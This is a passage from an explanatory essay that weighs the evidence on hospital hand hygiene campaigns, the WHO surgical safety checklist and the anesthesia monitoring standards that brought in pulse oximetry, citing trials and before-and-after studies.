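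Washing more often makes hands sorer, which discourages staff who do comply. *Improving compliance with hand hygiene in hospitals* (Pittet, 2000) treats skin lotion and easy access to somewhere to clean the hands as prerequisites for good compliance. Some staff believe that wearing gloves makes hand hygiene unnecessary, but gloves carry germs from one patient to the next just as skin does.

Senior colleagues often set a poor example. Pantle, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2009), in *A statewide approach to systematising hand hygiene behaviour in hospitals*, describe a campaign across the 208 public hospitals of New South Wales in 2006 and 2007. They suspect that doctors' rates stayed low partly because leading doctors did not model the behaviour. Senior doctors also still kept asking the campaign staff for evidence that hand hygiene worked.

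### Alcohol rub and the Geneva programme

Alcohol rub takes 20 to 30 seconds, about half as long as soap and water, and needs no sink, so a nurse can use it at the bedside while talking to the patient. The total for 100 occasions falls to between 33 and 50 minutes.

The best-known test of hand rub was at the University of Geneva Hospitals. After a first survey in December 1994, the hospital put rub at bedsides and gave every health worker a flat pocket bottle. *Hand Hygiene During Routine Patient Care Is Important* (Walling, 2001) recounts that the hospital also hung regularly changing posters at more than 250 sites and sent out results in newsletters with the pay slips. Senior managers made the campaign a priority. *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* (Pittet and colleagues, 2000) reports seven surveys up to December 1997, covering more than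 20,000 occasions for hand hygiene. Compliance rose from 48% to 66%. Handwashing with soap stayed about level, so nearly all of the gain came from rub.

Nurses and nursing assistants accounted for most of the improvement, reaching rates of 70% to 80%. Doctors switched from soap to rub, but their rate stayed at about 30%, which suggests that having to use a sink was not the only obstacle.

The share of patients with a hospital infection fell from 16.9% in 1994 to 9.9% in 1998. Transmission of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, fell by more than half. A before-and-after study of one hospital cannot show that the campaign caused these declines, because the hospital might have improved other precautions at the same time. It also cannot separate the effect of the rub from the effects of the posters and the managers' attention.

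The size of the 41% fall in infections is a reason for caution. Missed occasions for hand hygiene fell from 52% to 34%, a drop of about a third. If infections spread by hand fall in proportion to missed occasions, and hands spread 20% to 40% of all infections, total infections should have fallen by only 7% to 14%. Hand rub may clean better than soap, and hands may spread more than 40% of infections, but something besides compliance probably contributed.

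Later studies of similar programmes have not settled this. *Multimodal Hand Hygiene Interventions and Clinical Healthcare-Associated Infection Outcomes* (Doaga Pruna, Davidescu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 non-randomised studies of programmes covering several wards or a whole hospital. Infections generally fell, but results for individual bacteria such as MRSA were mixed, and all 12 studies had a serious or critical risk of bias. The doctors in New South Wales were therefore partly right. There is good reason to believe that clean hands prevent infection, but the evidence of how many infections a campaign prevents is much weaker.

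### Monitoring, and what happens when it stops

Electronic badges can record who uses a dispenser, so managers can give staff feedback without posting an auditor on the ward. The largest study of them, by Staats, Dai and colleagues (2019), followed more than 5,200 caregivers in 42 American hospitals for up to three and a half years. UCLA Anderson Review reports that dispenser use rose from 28 to 46 times per bed per day when tracking began, while use by workers without badges did not change. Use kept rising until the twentieth month. By the end of the third year it had fallen back to its level in the first month of tracking, still well above the level before tracking.

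Some units then stopped tracking individuals but kept counting dispenser use. Use there fell to about 28 times per bed per day, below the average of 35 before the programme. Staats and colleagues suggest that tracking had crowded out people's own motivation to clean their hands. But the units that stopped were not chosen at random, so use may have fallen because their managers had lost interest in hand hygiene, which would also explain why they dropped the badges.

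A smaller study suggests that measurement does little unless somebody discusses the results. In *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), sensors tracked hand hygiene among 72 doctors and nurses in a surgical department throughout the study. Compliance was 58% while management held meetings to present the data and 46% after the meetings ended. It was 34% during the pandemic, when staff had more reason to fear infection. That low pandemic rate may not be typical, because compliance at one of the Dutch general practices rose from 42% before the pandemic to 56% during it.

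The best summary of what raises compliance is still Cochrane's *Methods to improve healthcare worker hand hygiene to decrease infection* (2017), a review of 26 studies, 14 of them randomised. It concludes, from a single study, that putting hand rub close to where staff need it probably improves compliance slightly. It also concludes that feedback may improve compliance. Education and reminders may also help, but the evidence for them is weak.

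### The WHO's programme and its 2026 target

The WHO began a worldwide hand hygiene campaign in 2005, based on the same ideas as Geneva. Its strategy combines supplies at the bedside with training, feedback, reminders and a culture in which managers take safety seriously. WHO's *Key facts and figures* warns that training will not have a lasting effect without the other parts.

Hospitals that use the combined strategy get very different results. In *Impact of a multimodal hand hygiene intervention on methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus carriage* (2026), compliance in Libya rose from 43% to 71%, and doctors improved nearly as much as nurses. In *Impact of WHO multimodal strategy on hand hygiene in a Tunisian hospital* (2026), compliance in intensive care rose only from 28% to 31%, and the emergency department reached only 13%. Both studies compared compliance before and after the intervention.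 Clancy, Delungahawatta and Dunne reviewed 57 trials in *Hand-hygiene-related clinical trials reported between 2014 and 2020* (2021) and found modest to moderate gains from both combined programmes and single measures. Cochrane could not tell whether the full WHO strategy raises compliance.

WHO's *World Hand Hygiene Day 2026* (2026) also sets a target for every country to monitor compliance and give feedback on it by the end of 2026, at least in its reference hospitals. Many countries are starting from a low base. CMM's *WHO Cites Slow Progress in Preventing Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports that only 6% of countries met all the WHO's minimum requirements for infection control in 2023–24. The Australian figures suggest that a country could meet the target with audits that greatly overstate compliance.

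### Where there is nowhere to wash

In intensive care units, hand hygiene compliance averaged 64.5% in high-income countries and 9.1% in low-income ones, according to WHO figures up to 2018. PAHO's *WHO calls for better hand hygiene and other infection control practices* says that staff in the poorest units often have no facilities for cleaning their hands, so the difference should not be put down to attitude.

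WHO/UNICEF's *Progress on water, sanitation, hygiene, environmental cleaning and waste management* (2026) estimates that 89% of the world's health facilities have working hand hygiene supplies where staff treat patients. Only 72% also have them near the toilets, as the standard for a basic service requires, and 8%, serving 652 million people, have them in neither place. In sub-Saharan Africa, 34% of facilities meet the basic standard. The global share meeting it was 55% in 2015, but much of the apparent progress may come from changes in which countries had data. The 2025 estimate includes India, at 94%, which the 2015 estimate did not, and no longer includes China, at 36%.

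These figures overstate access to supplies, because a facility counts as equipped if just one treatment area has them. In Zambia, 98% of facilities had supplies in at least one treatment area, but only 67% had them in every area. A nurse on a ward without supplies cannot comply, however strong the evidence or feedback. But supplies alone are not enough. The New South Wales campaign nearly quadrupled monthly purchases of hand rub and left containers for 70% of beds, yet doctors' compliance was still poor.

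## Do surgical checklists save lives, and why did results differ?

Hospitals took up the surgical checklist quickly. The WHO launched it in June 2008. By January 2009, when the main study of its effect on patients appeared, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national programmes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Ten years after the launch, hospitals in 70% of countries reported using it, according to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*. The checklist probably saves lives, but fewer than the 2009 study suggested, and many teams that have adopted it do not carry it out.

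### Three pauses in an operation

The checklist has 19 items, most of which careful teams already did some of the time. One person, often a nurse, leads the team through them aloud and should hold up the operation until the right colleague has answered each one. The WHO manual (2009) allows about a minute for each of the three pauses.

"Sign in" comes before the anesthetic. The nurse and the anesthetist ask the patient to confirm their name, the operation, its site and their consent. They check that the surgeon has marked the site on the skin and that a pulse oximeter, which tracks oxygen in the blood, is working. They also review allergies, breathing difficulties and the risk of losing more than half a litre of blood.

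"Time out" comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon, anesthetist and nurse must each confirm aloud who the patient is, which operation is planned and where on the body, such as a hernia repair on the right side. The surgeon describes any unusual steps, the likely blood loss and how long the operation should take, and then the anesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. They also confirm that the patient has had preventive antibiotics within the past hour and that any scans the team needs are on display.

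At "sign out", before the patient leaves the operating room, the nurse confirms which operation the team performed, accounts for every needle, sponge and instrument, and reads the specimen labels aloud. The team notes any faulty equipment and discusses what to watch for during recovery.

The antibiotic check has the clearest mechanism for preventing harm. Surgical teams often give antibiotics too early or forget them. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier research in which proper use of antibiotics cut wound infections by 33% to 88%.

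The checks on identity and site guard against rarer errors. *Surgical checklists* counts more than 9,000 cases in the United States between 1990 and 2010 in which surgeons operated on the wrong site or patient, did the wrong operation or left something inside the patient. About 6.6% of those patients died, or roughly 30 a year. Even if the true number was several times higher, preventing all these errors would barely change the overall death rate from surgery.

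The introductions and the discussion are meant to encourage people to speak up. A nurse who has already given her name and been asked for her concerns may find it easier to interrupt a surgeon later. Speaking up could prevent many kinds of harm, but it is the hardest part of the checklist's effect to measure.

### The pilot in eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in 2007 and 2008 at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and rural Tanzania. Each hospital picked one to four operating rooms, named a local leader and had a full-time data collector. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after it. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

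This was only a before-and-after study. The researchers reasonably argue that an existing trend is unlikely to have produced so large a change in under a year. They also found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room. But staff knew their hospital was taking part in a study and may have been more careful because of it.

The results from individual hospitals are mixed evidence for the checklist. At one of the poorer sites, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist plausibly explains both changes. Excluding that hospital, complications still fell from about 10% to 7% across the other seven. But one of the richer hospitals was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and that share did not change. Its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%,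 and its deaths from 1.0% to zero. That improvement came either from the new conversations or from something other than the checklist.

The study also recorded only about 90 deaths across both periods, so a rough 95% interval for the relative fall in the death rate is wide, from 20% to 65%. In the four richer hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from about 18 deaths to 11, which could easily be due to chance.

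### The mandate in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records to compare two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist and the other beginning three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days of surgery or during the hospital stay went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

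The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.03). This is the odds of dying after the checklist was introduced divided by the odds before. Because deaths were rare, it is close to the ratio of the two death rates, so 0.91 means about 9% fewer deaths. The second period covered 106,370 patients, of whom about 755 would have died at the old rate. The table shows how many would have died for different sizes of effect.

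| Effect of the checklist | Odds ratio | Deaths among 106,370 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the interval | 1.03 | 778 (23 more) |
| No effect | 1.00 | 755 |
| Best estimate | 0.91 | 687 (68 fewer) |
| Bottom of the interval | 0.80 | 604 (151 fewer) |
| Same effect as in the pilot | 0.53 | 400 (355 fewer) |

The Ontario result therefore rules out anything close to a halving of deaths, but it is consistent with either a useful benefit or none. If the 9% reduction was real, it would amount to about 280 lives a year in Ontario alone. The two studies also conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the smallest plausible benefit in the pilot and the largest in Ontario are both about 20%.

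The result for complications is weaker evidence because Urbach and colleagues counted complications using administrative records, which miss many of them, while the pilot had trained staff looking for them.

### Why the results differed

Researchers from both studies debated this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), published in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. David Urbach and Justin Dimick thought it was. They wrote that a halving of surgical deaths was implausible, because modern hospitals already required most of the steps and nobody had proved that any single step reduces deaths. They still wanted hospitals to use the checklist, because it improves teamwork and gives nurses a larger role. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's introduction, replied that it saves lives when hospitals get proper help introducing it.

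Teams in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The province's hospitals reported 92% compliance in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that. Studies elsewhere have found much lower compliance. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the compulsory checklist in 39% of operations. Gawande has described a British study in which nearly all staff said they used the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a recent audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had left the form blank in 38% of emergency operations.

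Poor compliance could explain the whole gap between the two studies. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when teams carry it out, and they do so 39% of the time, deaths should fall by about 18%, which is within Ontario's confidence interval. A fall of 9% would need compliance of about 20%. But this calculation assumes the pilot teams used the checklist perfectly, and only 57% of their patients got all six measured steps. We also don't know Ontario's true compliance rate, because the study had only the hospitals' own reports.

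At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before for patients whose teams completed the checklist, and no lower for the rest. Full use of the checklist may explain some of this difference, but the patients whose teams completed it were probably safer to begin with, because teams are more likely to finish a checklist in a calm, planned operation than in an emergency. Urbach and colleagues make the same point, and 77% is too large to believe as the effect of a checklist.

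Haynes and Gawande object that the Ontario analysis came too soon after hospitals adopted the checklist. Their own pilot started counting in the first week of use, which weakens this objection. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results with longer and shorter periods. Teams with less help may have needed more time, but hospitals that started early did no better than those that started late.

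Ontario's patients were at lower risk on average, since 61% had outpatient surgery and a fifth had eye operations. That left fewer deaths to prevent, but it doesn't explain why the death rate fell by such a small percentage among high-risk patients. Ontario's inpatients had a higher starting death rate than the pilot's patients, and it fell by only about 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%. For emergency operations, the death rate fell by about 9%, from 4.51% to 4.12%.

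The pilot probably overestimated the checklist's benefit. Its result was based on a few dozen deaths at hospitals whose managers had agreed to support the project. Studies at single hospitals found similar benefits, but hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them. In Ontario, six of 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the checklist was introduced, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals, but a study of any one of the six would have found a benefit.

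Lucian Leape, a retired surgeon and a founder of the patient safety movement, wrote *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. It begins with the pressure on policymakers to regulate when good ideas spread slowly. In an interview with AHRQ, an American health agency, he admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists and said he first assumed something was wrong with the study (*In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD*, 2015). He came to think that most of Ontario's hospitals had tried sincerely but lacked the training and support to change how their teams worked.

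He may be right, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an educational programme or other special measure to introduce the checklist. We don't know how much these involved, and some may have been a single lecture. But if we blame every poor result on poor implementation, no result can count against the checklist. To test the explanation, researchers would need to give some hospitals support in introducing the checklist and compare them with hospitals that didn't get it.

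### What happened with more support

Four other programmes come closer to such a test. Neily, Mills and colleagues studied American veterans' hospitals in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Norway, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues examined a national safety programme in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*. The fourth is a voluntary programme in South Carolina, which both sides of the *BMJ* debate cited.

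| Programme | How hospitals introduced the checklist | Deaths | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospitals | Compulsory team training and a year of coaching | 1.7% to 1.4% | Hospitals not yet trained: 1.5% to 1.4% |
| Norway | Standard lectures and materials, in random order | 1.6% to 1.0% (could be chance) | Departments not yet using it |
| South Carolina | Voluntary team training and coaching | 22% lower where hospitals finished | Other hospitals: no such fall |
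| Scotland | National safety programme | 37% lower | Non-surgical patients: no such fall |

The veterans' programme is the best evidence that training helps. Each hospital prepared for two months and then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, guided by a checklist their hospital had written. Trainers then coached them by telephone every quarter for a year. Deaths fell by 18% in the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% in the 34 still waiting to be trained. Deaths fell by about another 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital had been in the programme.

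However, the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate and both groups ended at the same rate, so some of the extra improvement may be regression to the mean. When Neily and colleagues matched hospitals on their starting rates and other characteristics, the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group. The order of training was not random, and regional directors had ranked their preferred dates partly by how ready their hospitals were. Even if training caused all of the extra improvement, it amounts to about 11 percentage points, which is much closer to Ontario's 9% than to the pilot's 47%.

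In Norway, five surgical departments in two hospitals began using the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The 11.5% figure excludes 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist. Including them gives 12.4%, which is still a large fall. But it also implies that about 15% of those 820 operations had complications, well below the old rate, so complications fell even when teams did not complete the checklist.

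The mix of patients probably explains part of this. Orthopedics started using the checklist first, so it made up a third of the operations before the checklist and more than half of those after it, and its patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a complication roughly halved, although that analysis also left out the 820 operations. There were only about 50 deaths in the trial, too few to settle whether the checklist prevents them. Nearly all of the fall in deaths came from the smaller hospital, where the death rate went from 1.9% to 0.2%. At the larger hospital, it went from 1.4% to 1.3%.

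Urbach and Dimick emphasise that deaths did not fall across South Carolina as a whole, while Haynes and Gawande emphasise the 22% fall in deaths in the hospitals that completed the programme. Both describe the same study accurately. Hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme probably have more motivated staff, and might have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies may select hospitals that were ready to improve, but they answer that even motivated teams need tools.

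Scotland's result is harder to dismiss as selection, since it covers every acute hospital in the country. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, surgical mortality was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the programme and by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care overall probably does not explain the change. But the programme also included other measures to make surgery safer (Medical Xpress, 2019), and the study cannot separate their effects from the checklist's. Gawande also advised the programme, and he and Haynes co-wrote the study.

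Together, these studies suggest that a checklist with decent training could plausibly reduce deaths by about a tenth, and perhaps by more where hospitals put in sustained effort. None of them shows how much of the reduction comes from the checklist and how much from the training.

### What surgeons objected to

Surgeons give up some authority when they use the checklist, because it allows a nurse to make them wait. Leape calls the operating room the most hierarchical place in medicine, where everyone treats the surgeon as captain of the ship. In his 25 years as a surgeon, he felt sure he would one day operate on the wrong side of a patient's body, and it never occurred to him that anyone else was responsible for preventing it. WHO warned hospitals that whoever ran the checklist might irritate the rest of the team, and told them to choose that person carefully.

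Some surgeons also took the checklist as a slight on their skill. When Leape was young, he would write the steps of an unfamiliar operation on a small card the night before and memorise them. A colleague later asked why he hadn't posted the list on the wall, and he said he had never thought of it. He supposes it might have been embarrassing, because surgeons feel they have to project confidence. So a surgeon could find a checklist useful and still dislike going through one in front of the staff.

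The complaint about time is easier to test. Three one-minute pauses in each of Ontario's roughly 437,000 operations a year would take about 22,000 hours. If the checklist prevented 280 deaths, that would be around 80 hours of operating-room time for each life saved, which is well worth it. If it prevented none, those hours would be wasted. The pauses may also save time elsewhere. Haugen and colleagues found no significant change in how long patients spent in the operating room. Two-thirds of the trained veterans' hospitals reported being more efficient, and one in five reported shorter operations. Teams there described learning during the briefing that an implant or a piece of equipment was missing, while they could still do something about it.

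Using the checklist seems to have persuaded more surgeons than the published evidence did. In the pilot, the hospitals that introduced it in many operating rooms at once met the most resistance. WHO therefore advised hospitals to start with one room and a willing team, and to have the heads of surgery, anesthesia and nursing use the checklist in their own operations. Near misses also helped persuade surgeons. Harvard Medical School's *Simple surgical checklist cuts deaths 40 percent* describes a patient in Boston who survived because the checklist had reminded the team to have enough blood ready. This account of what changed minds comes mostly from people who were promoting the checklist, and is based more on their impressions than on measurement.

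### What a mandate can and cannot enforce

Ontario's mandate got hospitals to adopt the checklist. More than a third of those in the study began in a single month, April 2010, shortly before public reporting started. But the ministry asked each hospital to calculate its own compliance rate, and a low one would have looked bad in public. A hospital could satisfy the rule just by completing the form. Haynes and Gawande describe a similar result in England, where an early mandate without support for hospitals led to very high documentation rates but patchy use.

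Compulsory programmes can work, as the veterans' programme did. An official order in October 2006 required every veterans' hospital that performed surgery and had an intensive care unit to take part, although regional directors had some say over when. The order covered the training as well as the checklist, and officials can check whether a hospital closed its operating rooms for a day or its staff joined a coaching call. South Carolina's programme was voluntary and seems to have done little for the hospitals that stayed out.

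A mandate can require anything an outsider can check, including training, equipment and the timing of antibiotics, but it cannot make a surgeon listen when a nurse raises a concern. It can only require the conditions that make listening more likely, and these cost money. Leape said that if he ran a state's health system, he would ask the legislature for $10 million just to introduce the checklist properly, and that the legislators would think he was crazy.

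Mandates can also limit what researchers learn afterwards. Haugen and colleagues point out that a randomised trial was no longer possible in countries such as the United Kingdom, where the checklist was already national policy. Ontario's hospitals started using the checklist at different times over more than two years. If the ministry had assigned those dates at random and sent observers to a sample of operations, it could have found out whether the checklist reduced deaths and whether teams were using it.

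## Why did anesthesiologists accept monitoring standards so quickly?

Many surgeons disliked having to stop for a checklist, but more than twenty years earlier anesthesiologists had accepted, with little complaint, detailed rules on what to watch during every operation. No trial had shown that the rules saved lives, but they mostly required what careful anesthesiologists already did, and accidents were costing the specialty a great deal of money. The best-known monitor, the pulse oximeter, spread before anyone required it, and researchers still can't say how many deaths it has prevented.

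### How patients died

A patient under general anesthesia often cannot breathe unaided, so the anesthesiologist passes a tube into the windpipe and connects it to a ventilator. If the tube goes into the esophagus instead, the ventilator pumps gas into the stomach. A hose can also come off the ventilator, or the oxygen supply can fail. Any of these can kill a healthy patient or cause brain damage within minutes.

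*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) covers 1,541 American malpractice claims. In 522 of them the harm came from a breathing problem, and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. The breathing tube had gone into the gullet in 94 cases. In another 196, reviewers could tell that the patient had not had enough air, but not exactly why. Anesthesiologists usually checked the tube by listening to the chest. In the gullet cases where they had recorded doing this, the check was wrong 48% of the time. Listening is more reliable than that in general, because a mistake caught in time seldom leads to a lawsuit, but a patient could still die after a doctor had done the usual check.

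Low oxygen was also hard to see. Anesthesiologists judged it from the colour of the patient's skin and the blood in the wound. In *Takuo Aoyagi, Ph.D., American Society of Anesthesiologists Honorary Member*, Hannenberg (2021) recalls dutifully writing "BRB", for "bright red blood", in the record. According to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020), many anesthesiologists checked the patient and the equipment about every five minutes, and some did crosswords in between.

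A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, shines red and infrared light through the skin. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two in a different ratio from oxygen-poor blood. The device uses only the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse, which comes from the arteries. The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi described the method in 1974, and the American company Nellcor began selling a practical monitor for operating rooms in about 1983. The pitch of its beep changed with the oxygen level, so an anesthesiologist could hear a drop without looking up.

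A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the gas the patient breathes out. If the breathing tube is in the esophagus, the reading drops to almost nothing within a few breaths, because the stomach doesn't give off carbon dioxide steadily as the lungs do. The reading also drops when a hose comes off. The oximeter reacts later to both problems because the body holds a small reserve of oxygen. But the oximeter can detect a failed oxygen supply, which a capnograph may miss because the patient goes on breathing out carbon dioxide.

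### Lawsuits and a television programme

In 1982 the American network ABC broadcast a programme called *The Deep Sleep: 6000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage*. Anesthesiologists were already expensive to insure. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, they made up 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) cites a national study from the 1970s in which anesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of claims and 11% of costs, so the average anesthesia claim cost about three times as much as the average claim overall.

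Most leaders of organized medicine wanted to change the law to limit lawsuits. Ellison Pierce, who was president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, thought the specialty should also prevent the injuries that led to them. He was especially worried about breathing tubes placed in the gullet by mistake, and set up a committee to write national standards. Its secretary, John Eichhorn, had led the Harvard committee that was writing rules for the university's hospitals.

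### What the rules required

Harvard adopted its rules in March 1985 and revised them that July. Gravenstein (1986) reprinted the text in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*. The anesthetist had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, keep the electrocardiogram on display and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. Alarms had to sound if a ventilator hose came off or if the oxygen in the breathing circuit ran low. The anesthetist also needed a way to take the patient's temperature. Some of the rules applied only "where not clinically impractical".

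Harvard's rules mainly required constant attention, and required machines only where attention had often failed. An anesthetist could meet the rule on circulation by keeping a finger on the patient's pulse, and the rule on breathing by watching the bag in the breathing circuit fill and empty. The rules did not require an oximeter or a capnograph.

The ASA adopted similar national standards in October 1986. They required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout, because some anesthesiologists still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. They also required continual checks on oxygenation, breathing, circulation and temperature, but only "encouraged" oximetry and capnography. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) reported at the time that the committee had debated making both compulsory and decided against it because the machines were expensive, might not perform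 consistently and might be in short supply.

Sales soon removed the last of these objections. Pierce predicted in 1987 that by the end of 1988 manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country. In October 1989 the ASA voted to require measurement of blood oxygen, which in practice meant oximetry, from 1 January 1990. *Further Changes in Basic Monitoring Standards Proposed* (Eichhorn, 1990) describes a similar compromise on carbon dioxide. The committee proposed requiring anesthesiologists to confirm the position of every breathing tube by detecting carbon dioxide, but they could use something cheaper than a capnograph, which many hospitals still lacked.

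The ASA therefore made oximetry a rule for all its members after most of them had started using it. Hannenberg cites malpractice cases in which patients died or suffered brain damage. The share of these patients monitored by oximetry rose very steeply between 1985 and 1988. Malpractice cases may not represent ordinary practice, but the rise fits the sales figures.

### Why there was little resistance

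Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1986), in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, reported that resistance to the rules was "anticipated but not seen". They were describing their own department, and some anesthesiologists elsewhere were angry at being told how to work. But the ASA easily passed its version two months after the Harvard paper appeared.

The simplest explanation is that most anesthesiologists had to change very little. The Harvard committee consulted the people who would have to follow the rules, and it wrote exceptions for unusual cases. Eichhorn and colleagues also warned that governments and insurers might impose worse rules if doctors did not act first.

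The standards also didn't require anyone to accept a new theory of disease, because every anesthesiologist already believed that lack of oxygen kills. Hannenberg writes that few could have practised for long without knowing of a patient who died because of a misplaced tube. These patients were often healthy people having routine operations, so it was hard to blame their deaths on anything else.

The oximeter also gave immediate feedback. An anesthesiologist using one can hear the tone drop, fix a loose hose and hear the tone recover, whereas a nurse who skips hand hygiene almost never learns which patient was harmed. The oximeter added very little work, and it replaced the awkward task of judging a patient's oxygen level by eye.

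Anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to accept the standards. By the late 1980s, insurers in several states were offering discounts to anesthesiologists who promised to use the monitors. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts agreed to discounts of 15% to 20% in 1987. Insurers in Alabama and Indiana offered 20%, and one in Kansas offered 25%. In Massachusetts the yearly premium was about $20,000 in 1988, so a 20% discount was worth about $4,000. An oximeter cost roughly $5,000 to $6,700, judging by one doctor's estimate for a 15-bed recovery room. The discount would have covered most of that in a year, and the hospital usually bought the machine anyway.

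That estimate comes from an opponent, Lawrence Priano of Oregon. Priano (1990), in *PACU Oximeters Criticized*, objected to requiring oximetry in recovery rooms when nobody had shown that it helped patients. He thought it would teach trainees to watch a number instead of the patient, and that hospitals would pass the cost on. He also quoted the anesthesiologist Arthur Keats, who had warned that making a monitor standard rules out the control group needed to test it. Priano and Keats were right that the evidence was missing, but Keats was too pessimistic about getting it, because a large trial was already under way in Denmark.

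### Why the word "standard" mattered in court

In an American malpractice case, the patient has to show that the doctor fell short of the standard of care, meaning the conduct a court expects of a competent professional. Without written rules, this depends heavily on expert witnesses, who often disagree and are influenced by how bad the patient's outcome was. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the injury in 21 real cases from permanent to temporary, or the reverse. The 112 reviewers were much more likely to call the same care inappropriate when they read that the injury was permanent.

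With a written rule, a lawyer could simply ask whether the ventilator alarm was on. Both committees deliberately called their rules "standards of care" instead of guidelines. Eichhorn writes that any doctor who willfully ignored them and injured a patient would be certain to lose in court. That is probably too strong, because the patient would still have to show that ignoring the rule had caused the injury. But few doctors would want to take the chance, and a doctor who had followed the rules had a better defence than before.

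Gravenstein saw early in 1986 that such rules would work without much science behind them. He wrote that anesthesiologists would find no evidence that any one set of rules helped the average patient. But once respected experts published a set, anyone who ignored it would have to answer whether following it could have hurt.

The legal force of the word "standards" has also made the profession wary of using it again. Eichhorn thinks the ASA is very unlikely to write any more detailed "standards of care", partly because of their legal implications. It now issues "practice parameters" after long evidence reviews, which the 1986 standards did not have to pass.

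### What the evidence shows

The main evidence for the Harvard rules is a before-and-after study, *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989). It found 11 serious accidents caused by anesthesia alone among about a million fairly healthy patients treated from 1976 to 1988, only one of them after the rules came in. Eight of the 11 came from a failure to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, and reviewers judged that monitoring could have prevented those eight.

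Islam and Auerbach note in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the difference was not statistically significant. If patients were spread evenly over the years, about a quarter had their operations under the new rules. If the rules had had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 11 accidents in that period, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about one in five.

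The result also depends on the starting date. Pierce wrote in 1989 that Harvard's insurer had seen no such accident in about 280,000 anesthetics since August 1985. He seems to have started counting just after the one accident that Eichhorn included. Moving the start by those few weeks lowers the probability of a record this good from about 20% to about 3%, which makes a weak result look strong.

*Randomized evaluation of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients* (Moller, Pedersen and colleagues, 1993) reports the largest test of oximetry, a Danish randomised trial in five anesthesia departments. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen, or hypoxemia, 19 times as often in patients who had an oximeter in the operating room and recovery room as in those who did not. The difference arose because staff without an oximeter missed most cases, not because patients with one were short of oxygen more often.

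Finding those cases did not improve results overall. Complications after surgery affected 10% of the patients with oximeters and 9.4% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance, and equal numbers died in hospital. Doctors saw signs that the heart muscle was short of blood in 12 patients with oximeters and 26 without, but the oximeter group did not have fewer heart attacks. Even so, 80% of the anesthesiologists who took part felt more secure with the device, and 18% said it had helped them avoid a serious event.

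*Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a Cochrane review by Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), found no evidence that oximetry changes the outcome of anesthesia. It covered five trials with 22,992 patients, but nine out of ten of them came from the Danish trial, so the review adds little to that trial's findings.

### Why the Danish trial could not settle the question

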